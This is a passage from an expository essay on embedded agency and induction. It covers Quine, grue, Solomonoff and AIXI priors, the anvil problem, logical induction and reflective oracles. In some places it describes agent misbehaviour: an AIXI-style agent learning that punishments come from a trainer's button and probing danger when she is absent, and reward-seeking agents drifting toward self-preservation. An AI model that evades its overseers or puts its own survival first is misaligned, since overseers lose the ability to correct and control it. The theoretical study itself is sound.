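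It answers that question with a calculation called the bridge transform, which compares how the physical world would look if the program's output were different. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp may depend on the result. If the lamp is always off for 0 and always on for 1, the world is certainly running the program. If the lamp behaves the same way for both, it is no evidence that the program is running. If the lamp is on 20 percent of the time for 0 and 80 percent for 1, the two patterns overlap by 40 percent, so the probability that the program is running is at least 60 percent.

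The agent then applies the test to itself. It knows its own source code, which takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, it imagines its code responding to a red room by raising the left hand, and then by raising the right. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the world must be running the code with a red room as its input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one.

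Every hypothesis still has to link data to the world through beliefs about how physical events depend on programs, and the agent has to learn which of these beliefs are right. But no hypothesis needs a separate rule to locate the observer, because the same calculation does this for all of them.

The theory also offers a substitute for Quine's community of speakers as a basis for agreement. Two agents with different sensors have no data in common, but they can still disagree about which programs the world is running and what those programs output. Kosoy conjectures but has not proved that agents in the same universe who share evidence would come to agree, since none of them gives its own viewpoint a special status. They would agree because they describe the same world in the same terms, not because they learned a language together as Quine's speakers did.

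### What the physicalist agent gives up

In the original version, the agent cannot want a program not to run. The bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the world might always reveal further programs. An agent that plans for the worst must therefore assume that any program it dislikes is running somewhere, whatever it does. Kosoy and Appel conclude that a selfish agent must regard its own death as the worst possible outcome and extra copies of itself as an improvement. People can easily imagine lives worse than no life at all, and Kosoy later called this mismatch the strongest objection to the theory.

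Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the restriction with a new bridge transform, using mathematics that Kosoy devised. An agent using it can conclude that a program is not running, and so can prefer that outcome. But with the new transform, making a hypothesis more specific can add possibilities, when it should only rule them out, as it did with the old one. In Ogren's example, the transform turns a hypothesis that allows every combination of physics and computation into a confident claim that the two are unrelated.

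In both versions, the agent can care only about computations. Kosoy told Filan that an agent built to make paperclips would want the world to run a computation in which there are many paperclips, and would be equally satisfied whether they were real or simulated. She thinks people may find this either objectionable or liberating, but it is a serious limitation for a designer who wants actual paperclips.

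Some of the old boundary also survives. Kosoy and Appel fix the set of possible observations in advance, so Yudkowsky's question about new sensors seems to apply to their agent too. The agent also has to trust its memory. It takes responsibility for an action only if the world ran its code at every earlier step of the history it remembers. Without this condition, somebody could start the agent with false memories, and it could never be sure it had learned anything. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists an uncorrupted memory among the assumptions that any formal guarantee will need. Physical memories do become corrupted, so this assumption keeps a weak form of the certainty claim in a theory that was meant to give the agent no special status.

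No such guarantees exist yet. Kosoy and Appel define what their agent should do but do not prove how fast it would learn, and Ogren considers this the largest remaining gap. We don't yet know whether an agent that starts from physics would learn about the world faster than one that starts from its own input and needs more complex hypotheses to connect that input to physics.

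## Where the starting assumptions come from, and whether they can be revised

To learn anything from its colours, Cai had to start by assuming that a grid of tiles explains them and that long explanations should be penalized. It learned neither assumption from the colours. Quine thought that people also begin with something they have not learned, and that scientists could find out what it is and where it came from.

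### The innate sense of similarity

In "Natural Kinds", an essay in the same 1969 book as "Epistemology Naturalized", Quine argues that induction depends on similarity. Somebody who falls ill after eating a red berry will avoid berries like it. But any two things are alike in some respect. The berry resembles a fire engine in colour and a pebble in size, and a creature that found all these resemblances equally strong would not know what to avoid. Because people need some standards of similarity to learn anything, Quine concludes that they are born with their first ones.

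Innate standards could have been a poor guide to nature, and Quine wants to explain why people are so good at picking out its regularities. He doesn't try to explain why nature has regularities at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as finding "some encouragement in Darwin". Creatures whose inductions are always wrong have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die" before they reproduce. The survivors passed on standards that worked well enough where they lived.

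Standards of similarity that help people find food may be no use in physics. Quine writes, "Color is king in our innate quality space" (quoted in Khalidi 2013, *Naturalizing Kinds*), but he thinks colours count for little in the universe at large. So scientists replace the innate standards. Chemists compare substances by their molecules, and biologists compare organisms by their ancestry or their genes. Khalidi gives the example of "vertebrate", a word biologists introduced for animals with a backbone. They later defined the group by common descent, and it now includes some animals that have no backbone. In "Natural Kinds", Quine describes a gradual move away from the "immediate, subjective, animal sense of similarity" (quoted in Evolving Thoughts 2012, *Evolution Quotes*).

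### Grue

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the word *grue*, which shows that evidence alone doesn't determine which generalization to believe. An emerald is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. They differ on emeralds mined in 2100 or later, which will be green if the first claim is true and blue if the second is. Nobody believes the second claim, but the evidence doesn't rule it out, and finding another thousand green emeralds this year wouldn't either.

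Goodman had an answer to the obvious objection that "grue" is an artificial word whose definition includes a date. He used a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue and examined before 2100, or green and not examined before then. A person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would find "green" artificial, because she would have to define it as "grue if examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen".

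Quine can explain why nobody grows up classing things as grue instead of green, since people are born finding green things alike. But his explanation doesn't show that they are right to expect green emeralds in 2100. Natural selection has so far acted only before 2100, when a creature with an innate sense of grue would sort leaves and fruit exactly as its neighbours do and leave as many offspring. A biologist could reply that evolution was far more likely to produce an eye that detects green, because that takes only pigments, while detecting grue would also take a way to track the date. This is a good explanation, but it relies on physics that the biologist expects to still hold after 2100.

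Quine knew that he was using induction to explain why induction works. He answers in "Natural Kinds" that philosophy and science are in the same boat, and Today in Science History's *Willard Van Orman Quine Quotes* gives his conclusion: "There is no external vantage point, no first philosophy." He relies on people's preference for green while explaining it, and he isn't trying to defend it to somebody who lacks it.

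### Grue in bits

Solomonoff's prior seems to break the tie, because it measures simplicity by the length of a program. If 0 stands for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one, "all green" becomes a program that prints 0 forever, and "all grue" becomes one that prints 0 until the switch and 1 afterwards. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, writes a similar pair of programs in Python, and the second is longer because it has to count.

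Suppose the grue program is 20 bits longer, which is about what it takes to pick one switching point out of a million. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. Before anyone has examined an emerald, the odds are therefore 2^20 to 1, or 1,048,576 to 1, in favour of green. After each observation, a Bayesian reasoner multiplies the odds by

(probability of the observation if all emeralds are green) / (probability of the observation if all emeralds are grue).

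Until the switch, both programs correctly predict every emerald's color with certainty, so this ratio is 1 and the odds stay at about a million to one, no matter how many emeralds the reasoner sees. Its preference for green comes entirely from its prior until the first emerald after the switch rules out one of the programs.

Program length also depends on the computer that runs the programs. Every universal computer can run any program, but computers differ in which operations have short instructions. An engineer could design one with a short instruction for "0 before the switch and 1 afterwards". Printing 0 forever would then take extra instructions to cancel the switch. Neth calls such a machine "gruesome". If the green program is 20 bits longer than the grue program on this machine, the odds after observing the same emeralds are about a million to one in favour of grue. Hutter considers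 Solomonoff's theory a promising solution to the problem of induction, but in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) he lists grue among its open problems.

Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually reply with the invariance theorem. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that makes computer U print the string x. For any two universal computers U and V, there is a number c such that, for every string x,

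K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The proof relies on U being universal, which means that some program, called a translator, makes it imitate V. Let c be the translator's length. U can print anything V can by running the translator followed by V's program. Since c does not depend on x, the disagreement between the two computers has a limit. In the emerald example, changing computers shifts the comparison by 40 bits, from 20 in favour of green to 20 in favour of grue, so the lengths of the two translators, one for each direction, must add up to at least 40 bits.

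The theorem also limits mistakes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that when a computable rule generates the data, the number of wrong predictions is at most some multiple of the length of the shortest program for that rule. Changing the computer changes this limit only by a constant. A reasoner with a gruesome computer may be wrong about the first emerald of 2100, but it will eventually stop making mistakes.

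The agent's predictions may still be wrong when they matter. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any short run of data and any finite continuation, there is a universal computer that predicts that continuation. The guarantee that the choice of computer eventually stops mattering also applies to the uncomputable ideal, and Neth points out that different computable approximations to it do not always come to agree, however much data they receive. A designer who relies on this guarantee is therefore assuming a property that her own machine may not have.

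### A bias that no evidence corrects

If a reasoner only makes predictions, its expectations don't affect what it observes, such as the color of the next emerald. An agent's observations depend partly on its actions. Leike and Hutter show that this makes a bad choice of universal Turing machine much more dangerous for an agent, and that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

Leike and Hutter's main example is a "dogmatic prior". It can be built for any policy that a computer could carry out, such as "never leave this room". They start from an ordinary universal prior and add a hypothesis on which the world behaves just as that prior predicts while the agent stays in the room, but never gives it any reward again if it leaves. They call this permanent loss of reward "hell", and show that some universal computer gives the hell hypothesis about 99 percent of the total weight. Staying in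 the room never lowers that figure, because both parts of the prior predict the same observations for an agent that stays. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, leaving is worth at most about 0.01. The agent will therefore stay as long as it expects more than 0.01 from staying, and it will never discover that there is no hell.

The hell hypothesis works like grue, except that it depends on the agent's own action, leaving the room, instead of a date. The year 2100 will arrive whatever anyone believes about emeralds, but the agent can choose never to leave the room.

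Another of their computers makes AIXI indifferent between its possible actions. In the simplest version, the agent acts only once and chooses between 0 and 1. The first bit of every program determines whether the computer reverses the agent's choice before passing it to the environment. For each program that leaves the choice alone, there is another of the same length that reverses it, so both actions have the same expected reward. A longer string of such bits extends this result to any finite lifetime.

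These results undermine Hutter's earlier claim that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI may stick to a policy that predicts only one bit in three correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. The theory's usual measure of intelligence also depends on the choice of computer, and for some choices, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

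Both computers are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that anyone looking for a "natural" computer should count them as unnatural. Nobody has found a definition of "natural" that excludes them. In 2010 Markus Müller looked for a stable set of probabilities over all universal computers, based on how likely they are to imitate one another given the lengths of their translators, but none exists. A designer could require short translators to and from some standard computer, but she would have to choose the standard. The test is also easy to pass in one direction. In the room example, the dogmatic computer can imitate the ordinary one with a translator of only 7 bits, although the translator in the other direction has to contain the whole policy.

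With more exploration, the agent would eventually leave the room. But to explore enough to correct any such prior, an agent has to take actions it considers likely to be disastrous, and in some worlds those actions would be disastrous.

### Choosing a bias

An AI designer has to choose a bias, and Quine's explanation of the human one suggests that she could start by copying people.

*Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), a short file stored under the initials of the AI researcher John McCarthy, divides philosophical problems into those that AI researchers must solve and those they must evade, and puts Quine's in the second group. It proposes imitating a baby, who has built-in prejudices about which similarities matter. Its account of these prejudices differs from Quine's. Children learn colour words late, despite their parents' efforts, and find "apple" easier than "yellow". Babies may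 therefore be born with a sense of separate objects, and colour may matter less to them than Quine supposed.

The notes also discuss a puzzle about ravens. A black raven supports "all ravens are black". That sentence is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", which a green leaf seems to support, yet nobody studies ravens by looking at leaves. Quine's answer is that "non-black" and "non-raven" do not pick out kinds that people can generalize about. The notes suggest giving the robot a limited language in which it cannot form the sentence about non-black things, inside a fuller language that it can use to talk about the limited one. An AI researcher is taking a question from Quine's epistemology, looking at what children do, and turning the answer into a design. The one-programme view needs work of this kind, though the notes concern a robot that forms simple generalizations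 and do not supply a prior over whole worlds.

A designer could also give the machine the results of science. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest placing existing scientific knowledge before the new data, so that a program has to reproduce the whole scientific record before it can predict anything else. This helps with grue, because a program that reproduces the record probably contains something like the physics of light, and blue emeralds would then be an exception to rules it already has. But the whole record dates from before 2100, so on some gruesome computer "physics as we know it until 2100, and something else afterwards" will still be the shorter program.

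*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) goes further and makes the physical universe the reference computer. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. This resembles the biologist's argument about eyes, since a device that detects grue needs room for a calendar. But a designer needs physics to work out how small a machine can be, so she would again rely on the science of her day. Solomonoff reportedly found an objective reference computer and rejected it because it contained no prior information. He thought subjectivity was a desirable and necessary part of his theory.

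This use of science is consistent with Quine's recommendation, because the designer, like his epistemologist, isn't trying to prove that science is justified. She wants to build a machine that learns, and she would be foolish to ignore what physicists and psychologists know.

The machine, by contrast, receives the designer's science as a prior, without her reasons for believing it, and interprets everything it later observes accordingly. If no observation could make the machine give up that science, the science has become a new foundation for it, even if it wasn't one for the designer. Whether the machine can revise the science depends largely on how she builds it in. If she only makes unscientific hypotheses less probable, a predictor can recover, because about 100 bits of evidence will offset a 100-bit penalty. But an agent may never collect that evidence, as the dogmatic prior shows. If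 she leaves those hypotheses out, no amount of evidence can lead the machine to accept them.

### Rebuilding the boat

Neurath compares people, who can revise any of their beliefs but not all at once, to sailors repairing their boat at sea. The sailors have no dock, so they cannot take the boat apart and start again with sound timber, as Descartes hoped to do with knowledge. They can replace any plank while standing on the others, and on a long enough voyage they may replace them all.

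In a 1951 passage quoted in Today in Science History, Quine includes the laws of logic among the statements that people might revise when experience conflicts with their theories. He also treats physical objects as posits that differ from Homer's gods "only in degree and not in kind". He believes in physical objects and not in the gods because the belief in objects has done more to help people organize their experience.

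The commenter on Less Wrong who wanted a Bayesian account to replace the boat was right that Bayes's rule is more precise. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, it is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

But the rule only moves probability among hypotheses that the reasoner already has. If P(H) is zero, P(H|E) is zero whatever the evidence. The reasoner cannot even state a hypothesis that the designer left out.

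Suppose a reasoner's only three hypotheses are that each toss of a coin has a 25, 50 or 75 percent chance of landing heads, regardless of earlier tosses. In fact, a machine is tossing the coin so that it alternates between heads and tails. After 100 tosses, the reasoner considers the 50 percent hypothesis more than 1.7 million times as likely as either alternative. It still gives the next toss even odds, and it always will. It has grown more confident in that hypothesis only because the other two predicted the tosses worse.

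Reserving some probability for "none of the above" does not solve this. To update that probability, the reasoner needs to know how likely each toss result would be if "none of the above" were true, and the hypothesis doesn't specify this.

The same gap can appear in a hypothesis space that seems broad. Carnap's early rule soon gives a high probability that the next raven is black. But after a million black ravens, it gives only about even odds that the next million will all be black, and in an endless series it gives zero probability that every raven is black, however many black ones have been seen. Hutter calls this the zero prior problem. Solomonoff's prior avoids it by giving positive weight from the start to a short program that prints "black" forever.

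Solomonoff's space includes every computable rule, but the guarantees for Bayesian learning still depend on the space leaving out nothing important. Meulemans and colleagues note that their agents' predictions converge on the truth when the space contains the universe the agents are in, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. They treat meeting this condition as a central and difficult part of designing an agent.

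Naturalized induction makes this harder. If hypotheses have to describe physical worlds, someone has to decide what counts as physical. Bensinger raised this problem himself in a discussion with a reader. Designers working around 1900 might have defined physical things as "made of atoms", and their AI could then have considered only arrangements of atoms. He asked which of today's assumptions will later seem similarly restrictive, and whether it would matter if the AI could consider only computable worlds and the real one was not computable. The reader thought this understated the danger. If our universe is a simulation, the universe outside it may follow rules that look nothing like physics, and an AI built to consider only physical theories could never discover that.

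Quine would have agreed with the reader, since he thought physical objects were posits that had to be justified like any others. Human physicists, unlike the imaginary AI of 1900, could also adopt a hypothesis they hadn't started with. Nobody had thought of quantum mechanics in 1890, so physicists couldn't have given it a low probability then and raised it later. People can invent new hypotheses while relying on the theories they already have, but Bayes's rule doesn't explain how they do it.

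### Logical induction

A different theory of learning comes closer to this. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, deals with uncertainty about mathematics. An ideal Bayesian reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs at once, but real reasoners have to wait for proofs and need sensible opinions in the meantime.

Their procedure works like a betting market. A share in a mathematical sentence pays one dollar if the sentence turns out to be true, and the share's price is the probability the procedure assigns to the sentence. The traders are computer programs, and the procedure gradually adds every program that runs reasonably fast. Each day it sets prices so that the traders already in the market could gain next to nothing overall, however the open questions turn out. As a result, no such program can make unlimited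 profits while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose the market keeps pricing claims like "this distant digit of pi is a 7" at 50 cents. A trader could sell one share in each of 100 such claims, take in 50 dollars, and later pay out only about 10, since roughly one digit in ten is a 7. It could repeat this indefinitely. To prevent that, the procedure has to bring the price down towards 10 cents, long before anyone has calculated the digits. Another trader might watch for days when "A or B" is cheaper than "A", and profit by buying the first and selling the second. That trader forces prices to conform to a law of logic without estimating whether A or B is true. Unlike Solomonoff induction, the procedure is computable, but it runs far too slowly to be useful.

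A recent post on Less Wrong treats this as the beginning of a formal account of science, in which traders play the role of theories. At any time, most theories are not yet under consideration, just as most traders have not yet entered the market. A theory can also have no implications for most subjects. The conservation of energy implies nothing about how fast tritium decays, whereas a Bayesian hypothesis has to assign a probability to every possible observation. Two good theories can both be right about different things, while Bayesian hypotheses divide a fixed total probability, so one can gain only if others lose.

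The post describes limits to its comparison between traders and scientific theories. Traders profit only from bets on what is still unknown, but scientists also give a theory credit for explaining old evidence. General relativity gained support by explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. When scientists repair a theory, it keeps most of its reputation, whereas a new trader inherits nothing from an old one. Wealth is also a poor measure of truth. If a successful trader split its money among a hundred slightly different copies of itself, each copy would have little money but be about as accurate as the original.

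One reader of the post defended the Bayesian ideal by arguing that scientists distrust explanations of old evidence only because they are bad at judging how complicated a theory is, and so fail to notice when someone has adjusted it to fit. A reasoner that could measure complexity exactly would not need to distinguish explaining old evidence from predicting new evidence. Rebuilding at sea, or revising assumptions while still relying on them, would then be a way to cope with measuring complexity badly. But a theory's measured complexity depends on the choice of reference computer, which puts an exact measure in doubt.

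Logical induction has a clear advantage over Bayesian updating for a reasoner in Neurath's position, because its guarantee does not require any trader to have a complete and correct account of the world. A trader that exploits a single regularity can improve the prices, and later traders can correct it. This is much like replacing a ship's planks one at a time, whereas Bayesian updating chooses among complete hypotheses.

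The procedure does not remove the need for starting assumptions. Another reader of the post pointed out that it works with any computable list of traders and any division of the starting money among them. The designer has to choose both, and this raises the grue problem again. If the market also covered emeralds, one trader might bet that the first emerald of 2100 will be green and another that it will be blue. Until then they could make the same bets on every other emerald and earn the same amounts, so the price of the bet on the 2100 emerald would depend on how much money each trader started with.

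The procedure also fixes several things that Quine would allow people to change. All the traders come from a list the designer settled at the start, even though they enter gradually. The method of proof determines which shares pay out, so the market can learn what follows from its axioms but cannot revise the axioms or the logic. Science has no equivalent of that method, because "all emeralds are green" is never conclusively confirmed. A market for scientific claims would have to pay out on single observations, and someone would have to decide beforehand what counts as one. Human scientists have revised even that, as biologists did when they changed what made an animal a vertebrate.

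## Whether a reasoner can appear in its own picture of the world

The biologists who redefined "vertebrate" were vertebrates themselves, and this didn't discredit their work. Quine thought epistemologists had no more reason to worry about being knowers who study knowing. AI theorists have found the same situation much harder to handle because they have to describe it mathematically.

### Reciprocal containment

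Quine used "reciprocal containment" to mean that epistemology is part of science and also studies science, including the psychology that epistemologists use. Epistemologists are in the same position as the people they study.

Quine describes the two containments as being "in different senses", which is one reason they don't conflict. On his view, epistemologists want to understand science as a process in the world, and they don't expect that understanding to be any better than the science it is about. He also doesn't require it to be complete. A psychologist can write a chapter on how people write psychology textbooks, and mention her own chapter as an example, without having to predict her next sentence.

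A designer who specifies a Bayesian reasoner must give it hypotheses that cover everything it might observe. Because the reasoner is part of the world, some of those hypotheses must describe a world in which it is weighing these same hypotheses, in enough detail to determine what it will do next. *Embedded Agency* adds the requirement that such an agent's models fit inside the world they model. A footnote to *Building Phenomenological Bridges* describes the difficulty as a regress, in which an agent that represented itself completely would have to represent itself representing itself, and so on without end.

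One reader called this obviously false, because a program can contain an exact description of itself, as quines (programs named after Quine) do. Another replied that a quine reproduces only its source code, not the contents of the machine's memory or the voltages in its circuits. A reasoner can hold the hypothesis "somewhere in this world a machine is running the following code", with its own code filled in, but it cannot keep a separate bit-by-bit record of its whole memory, because a machine with 1,000 bits of memory would need all 1,000 for the record. So a reasoner can refer to itself without much trouble, but the serious problem is working out what the description implies.

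### The diagonal argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam attacked Carnap's inductive logic with an argument that applies to any learning machine. According to Sterkenburg, Putnam concluded that no numerical degree of confirmation can be an adequate rational reconstruction of inductive reasoning. Quine gave up on rational reconstruction six years later, for reasons unrelated to computers.

The core of the argument is a procedure for building a sequence of bits from any prediction rule that a computer can carry out. Before writing each bit, the procedure uses the rule to calculate the probability of a 1. If that probability is at least one half, it writes 0, and otherwise it writes 1. The rule therefore never gives the bit that comes next a probability above one half.

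The recipe defeats Carnap's early rule, for example. After t bits, of which k were 1s, the rule gives the next 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(t + 2). Before any data this is 1/2, so the recipe writes 0. The probability then falls to 1/3, so the recipe writes 1. That brings the probability back to 1/2, and the recipe writes 0 again. The result is 010101 and so on, a simple pattern that Carnap's rule never learns.

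Cleverer rules produce messier contrary sequences, but a computer can always generate them, since it needs only the rule itself. So every computable learner fails on some computable pattern. A designer can add the missing pattern, but that creates a different learner, which fails on a different sequence.

If the reasoner is part of the world, someone could build a device that produces the contrary sequence. An engineer could wire a lamp to the reasoner's computer so that the lamp stays off whenever the reasoner gives it at least a 50% chance of being on, and lights up otherwise. Even if the reasoner knows its own code and the wiring diagram, it will assign at most a 50% chance to what the lamp actually does. Such a lamp is physically possible, so a hypothesis space for physical worlds should include it.

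Sterkenburg sees a conflict here between two demands, that a universal predictor learn every computable pattern and that it be computable itself. Solomonoff and Leonid Levin looked for a compromise. A computer can approximate Solomonoff's weights from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and adding a program's weight to the total whenever its output matches the data. The estimate rises towards the true value and never falls. Since no computer can find the exact values, none can carry out the contrary recipe. The contrary sequence still exists, but it isn't computable, so the method doesn't have to learn it.

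The compromise also lets Solomonoff's prior appear, in a limited sense, among its own hypotheses. The prior is a mixture of every weighting that a computer can approximate from below. A computer can approximate the mixture from below too, so the mixture is one of the weightings it covers.

The problem returns when the method has to predict. A prediction is one weight divided by another, and if both keep rising, the result can move up and down, so we can never tell how close it is to the truth. Wyeth and Hutter note that these conditional probabilities can fall outside the class, as a diagonal argument easily shows. Sterkenburg concludes that an extended version of Putnam's argument still defeats the proposal. Computable approximations don't help either, because for each one the recipe produces a sequence that the approximation fails to learn but the ideal would learn. This helps explain Neth's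 point that no computable approximation matches the ideal in the long run.

AIXI is even further outside its own hypothesis space. It calculates which action is best according to its beliefs rather than drawing its actions from them, and Wyeth and Hutter explain that this makes it harder to compute than any environment it considers. Therefore, none of those environments can contain AIXI. Bensinger concluded that no amount of evidence could convince AIXI that it exists.

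Hutter also defined a computable variant, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long that run for at most t steps in each cycle. AIXItl itself needs roughly t × 2^l steps per cycle, so it exceeds the time limit it sets for those programs. If l is 1,000, it needs more than 10^300 times as many steps as each program is allowed. Raising the limits also raises AIXItl's own running time, so it can model some of its parts but not the whole.

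### The anvil

The anvil problem is meant to show the harm this could do in practice. Bensinger imagines that engineers somehow obtain enough computing power to run AIXI and reward it for scientific discoveries. AIXI designs its own experiments, including dropping an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. It considers only which observations and rewards will follow the drop, and all its ordinary hypotheses predict some.

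Bensinger argues that the obvious repair, admitting programs that halt, is inadequate because an instruction to halt takes extra bits. Suppose one program accounts for everything AIXI has seen, and a second is identical except for a 12-bit addition that stops it when an anvil fills the camera's view. The second program starts with 1/4,096 of the first one's weight. No anvil has fallen yet, so nothing AIXI has observed can change that ratio. A special symbol for death would have the same defect. Bensinger compares AIXI to somebody whose toaster has burned and cut her in implausible ways all morning. She has good reason to expect another injury if she uses it again, but hardly any to think that the universe will end.

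As in the grue problem, the competing hypotheses fit all the evidence so far and differ only about what happens later, here after the anvil falls rather than after 2100. A reasoner who is wrong about emeralds will find out in 2100, but if AIXI is wrong about the anvil, it will be destroyed and can't learn from the mistake.

A program does not always need extra code to stop producing output, although Bensinger's argument assumes that it does. For example, a program might simulate a physical world, find the camera in it and copy out the camera's readings. When the simulated anvil crushes the camera, the program may go on looking for it forever without printing anything more. In this case, the programmer would need extra code to keep the data coming. One of Bensinger's readers pointed out that AIXI already considers programs that keep running without printing anything, and that one of them could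 be the most plausible hypothesis.

Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter developed this idea in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Because some programs fall silent, the probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. They interpret the missing part as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying:

probability of death at the next step = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts).

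"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" interprets any shortfall in the total probability AIXI gives to its next percepts as its estimated chance of death. If AIXI gives one percept a probability of 0.6 and the only other one 0.3, the remaining 0.1 is its chance of death. The paper shows that such an agent acts just as if the world had a death state that it could never leave and in which every reward was 0. On this reading, AIXI had a representation of death from the start.

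Whether AIXI avoids death also depends on where the designer sets zero on the reward scale. Suppose AIXI expects a reward of 0.3 at each of the next ten steps if it survives. Surviving is then worth 3 in total and dying now is worth 0, so it avoids the anvil. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, surviving is worth −7 and dying is still worth 0, so AIXI seeks the anvil out. For an agent that cannot die, the subtraction would make no difference. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, 2011) reached the related conclusion that once the environment can modify an agent's code, an agent that seeks reward comes to resemble one whose only purpose is to survive.

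Bensinger was therefore too quick to say that AIXI cannot represent the end of its experience. But the missing probability represents only an end to the data, not damage that leaves AIXI running with a faulty memory. AIXI still plans as though it will choose the best action at every later step, whatever has happened to its hardware.

One reader who had discussed the problem with Hutter reported that Hutter did not expect it to matter in practice. An agent with a camera can watch its own arm move and will form a model of its hardware from what it sees. The reader added that this model might leave out the part that produces and stores the agent's actions. That is a large exception, because the agent most needs to protect that part.

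Others proposed training AIXI to keep away from danger, as parents do with toddlers. Bensinger thought it would learn the wrong lesson. If a trainer punishes AIXI a little more with each step it takes towards a cliff, it can notice that the punishments come from her pressing a button. It then has a reason to find out what happens at the edge of the cliff when she isn't there. It may also think a large reward could be waiting at the bottom, because small punishments haven't taught it to expect a permanent loss.

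### An agent that its world computes

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, made a more radical change. They objected that in the usual framework the agent computes outside the environment, and they removed this separation in two stages. First they moved the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each time step the agent proposes its next version, and the environment returns the version it actually gets, but a separate and possibly infinite computer still runs the agent. In the second stage the environment itself runs the agent, which therefore has only as much time and memory as the environment provides.

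The resulting definition is short. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the agent's successive states, each including its code and memory. Then

V(s₁ … sₜ₋₁) = the sum over all possible sₜ of ρ(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(s₁ … sₜ) + V(s₁ … sₜ)].

Here ρ is the best available estimate of how the world works, u scores each history between 0 and 1, and γₜ sets how much step t counts. The best agent is the initial state s₁ with the highest value among those up to a fixed length. The formula no longer contains actions or percepts.

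Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square patch of cells, and a pattern inside it serves as its "heart". The score is 1 as long as the heart survives and 0 afterwards, so the best patch is the one whose heart should last longest. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart, so the patch may have to detect and dodge them. After the first few steps, there may be no clear boundary between the patch and the rest of the grid.

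Orseau and Ring suggested picturing the world as a computer with several memory tapes, one of them for the agent. In a discussion that a reader copied into the comments on *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Yudkowsky said this proposal was still basically Cartesian, because he thought a separate tape preserved the division between agent and world. He also noticed that the proposal had no bridging laws.

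The complaint about the tape seems mistaken. Joshua Fox replied that the environment uses the agent's tape like any other, and that nothing isolates the agent's cells in the Game of Life. Another participant, Tsvi BT, agreed that the formula treats the agent like everything else once it is running. He objected instead that the score depends only on the agent's state, although people care about the whole world. But Orseau and Ring allow the later states to cover the entire environment.

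Yudkowsky's other, stronger complaint was that the equation did nothing to show how an agent could represent itself within a universe. He said he could produce unlimited valid statements of a challenge. Tsvi BT, who was defending the formula, called it correct but "just about useless", because maximizing V amounts to building a good AI. An embedded agent changes its world just by calculating, so working out the effects of its own actions involves self-reference. Orseau and Ring say openly that their framework "circumvents" this issue by evaluating every candidate agent and selecting the best, which may or may not reason about itself.

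So the self-reference has moved from the agent to whoever selects it, who needs an estimate of how the world works and has to compare candidates as if from outside. Orseau and Ring observe that the programmers are part of the environment, which is very close to Quine's remark about the investigator. But their formula doesn't represent this. It assumes that somebody can freely set the first state and that the world determines what happens after that.

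They also found a case similar to the contrary lamp. When the environment contains the agent's code, the rewards can depend on which agent it is. For every agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as all the others in every environment, even in the long run.

### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor addressed the diagonal argument directly in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2015). They used oracles, which in the theory of computation are hypothetical devices that answer questions no program can answer. An ordinary oracle doesn't solve the problem, because a reasoner that has one can predict worlds without it but needs a stronger oracle to predict worlds that have it too.

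A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than some number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

That exception solves the problem of the lamp. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it is more than 50 percent likely to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always gives the same answer, the program's output makes that answer wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50 percent, where the oracle may answer at random. The reasoner can then predict the lamp as well as anyone can predict a coin toss. Players who try to outguess each other at rock-paper-scissors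 settle into random choices for much the same reason, and the proof that reflective oracles exist resembles the proof that such games have equilibria.

With a reflective oracle, a version of AIXI is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so those worlds can contain agents like it. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. Jan Leike and two colleagues showed in 2016 that a computer can approximate one such oracle in the limit. Reflective AIXI therefore has a randomized approximation that a computer can run for any length of time, which is a stronger result than any researchers had proved about AIXI itself.

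Wyeth and Hutter see one serious limitation, which is that reflective AIXI still assumes an agent with unlimited computing power, and they don't know how it would treat improvements to itself. An agent that can already complete any calculation it needs has little reason to want a faster processor. The approach fits the reasoner's computation into its hypothesis space, but it doesn't by itself explain how damage to a particular piece of hardware would change that computation.

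### Predicting one's own actions

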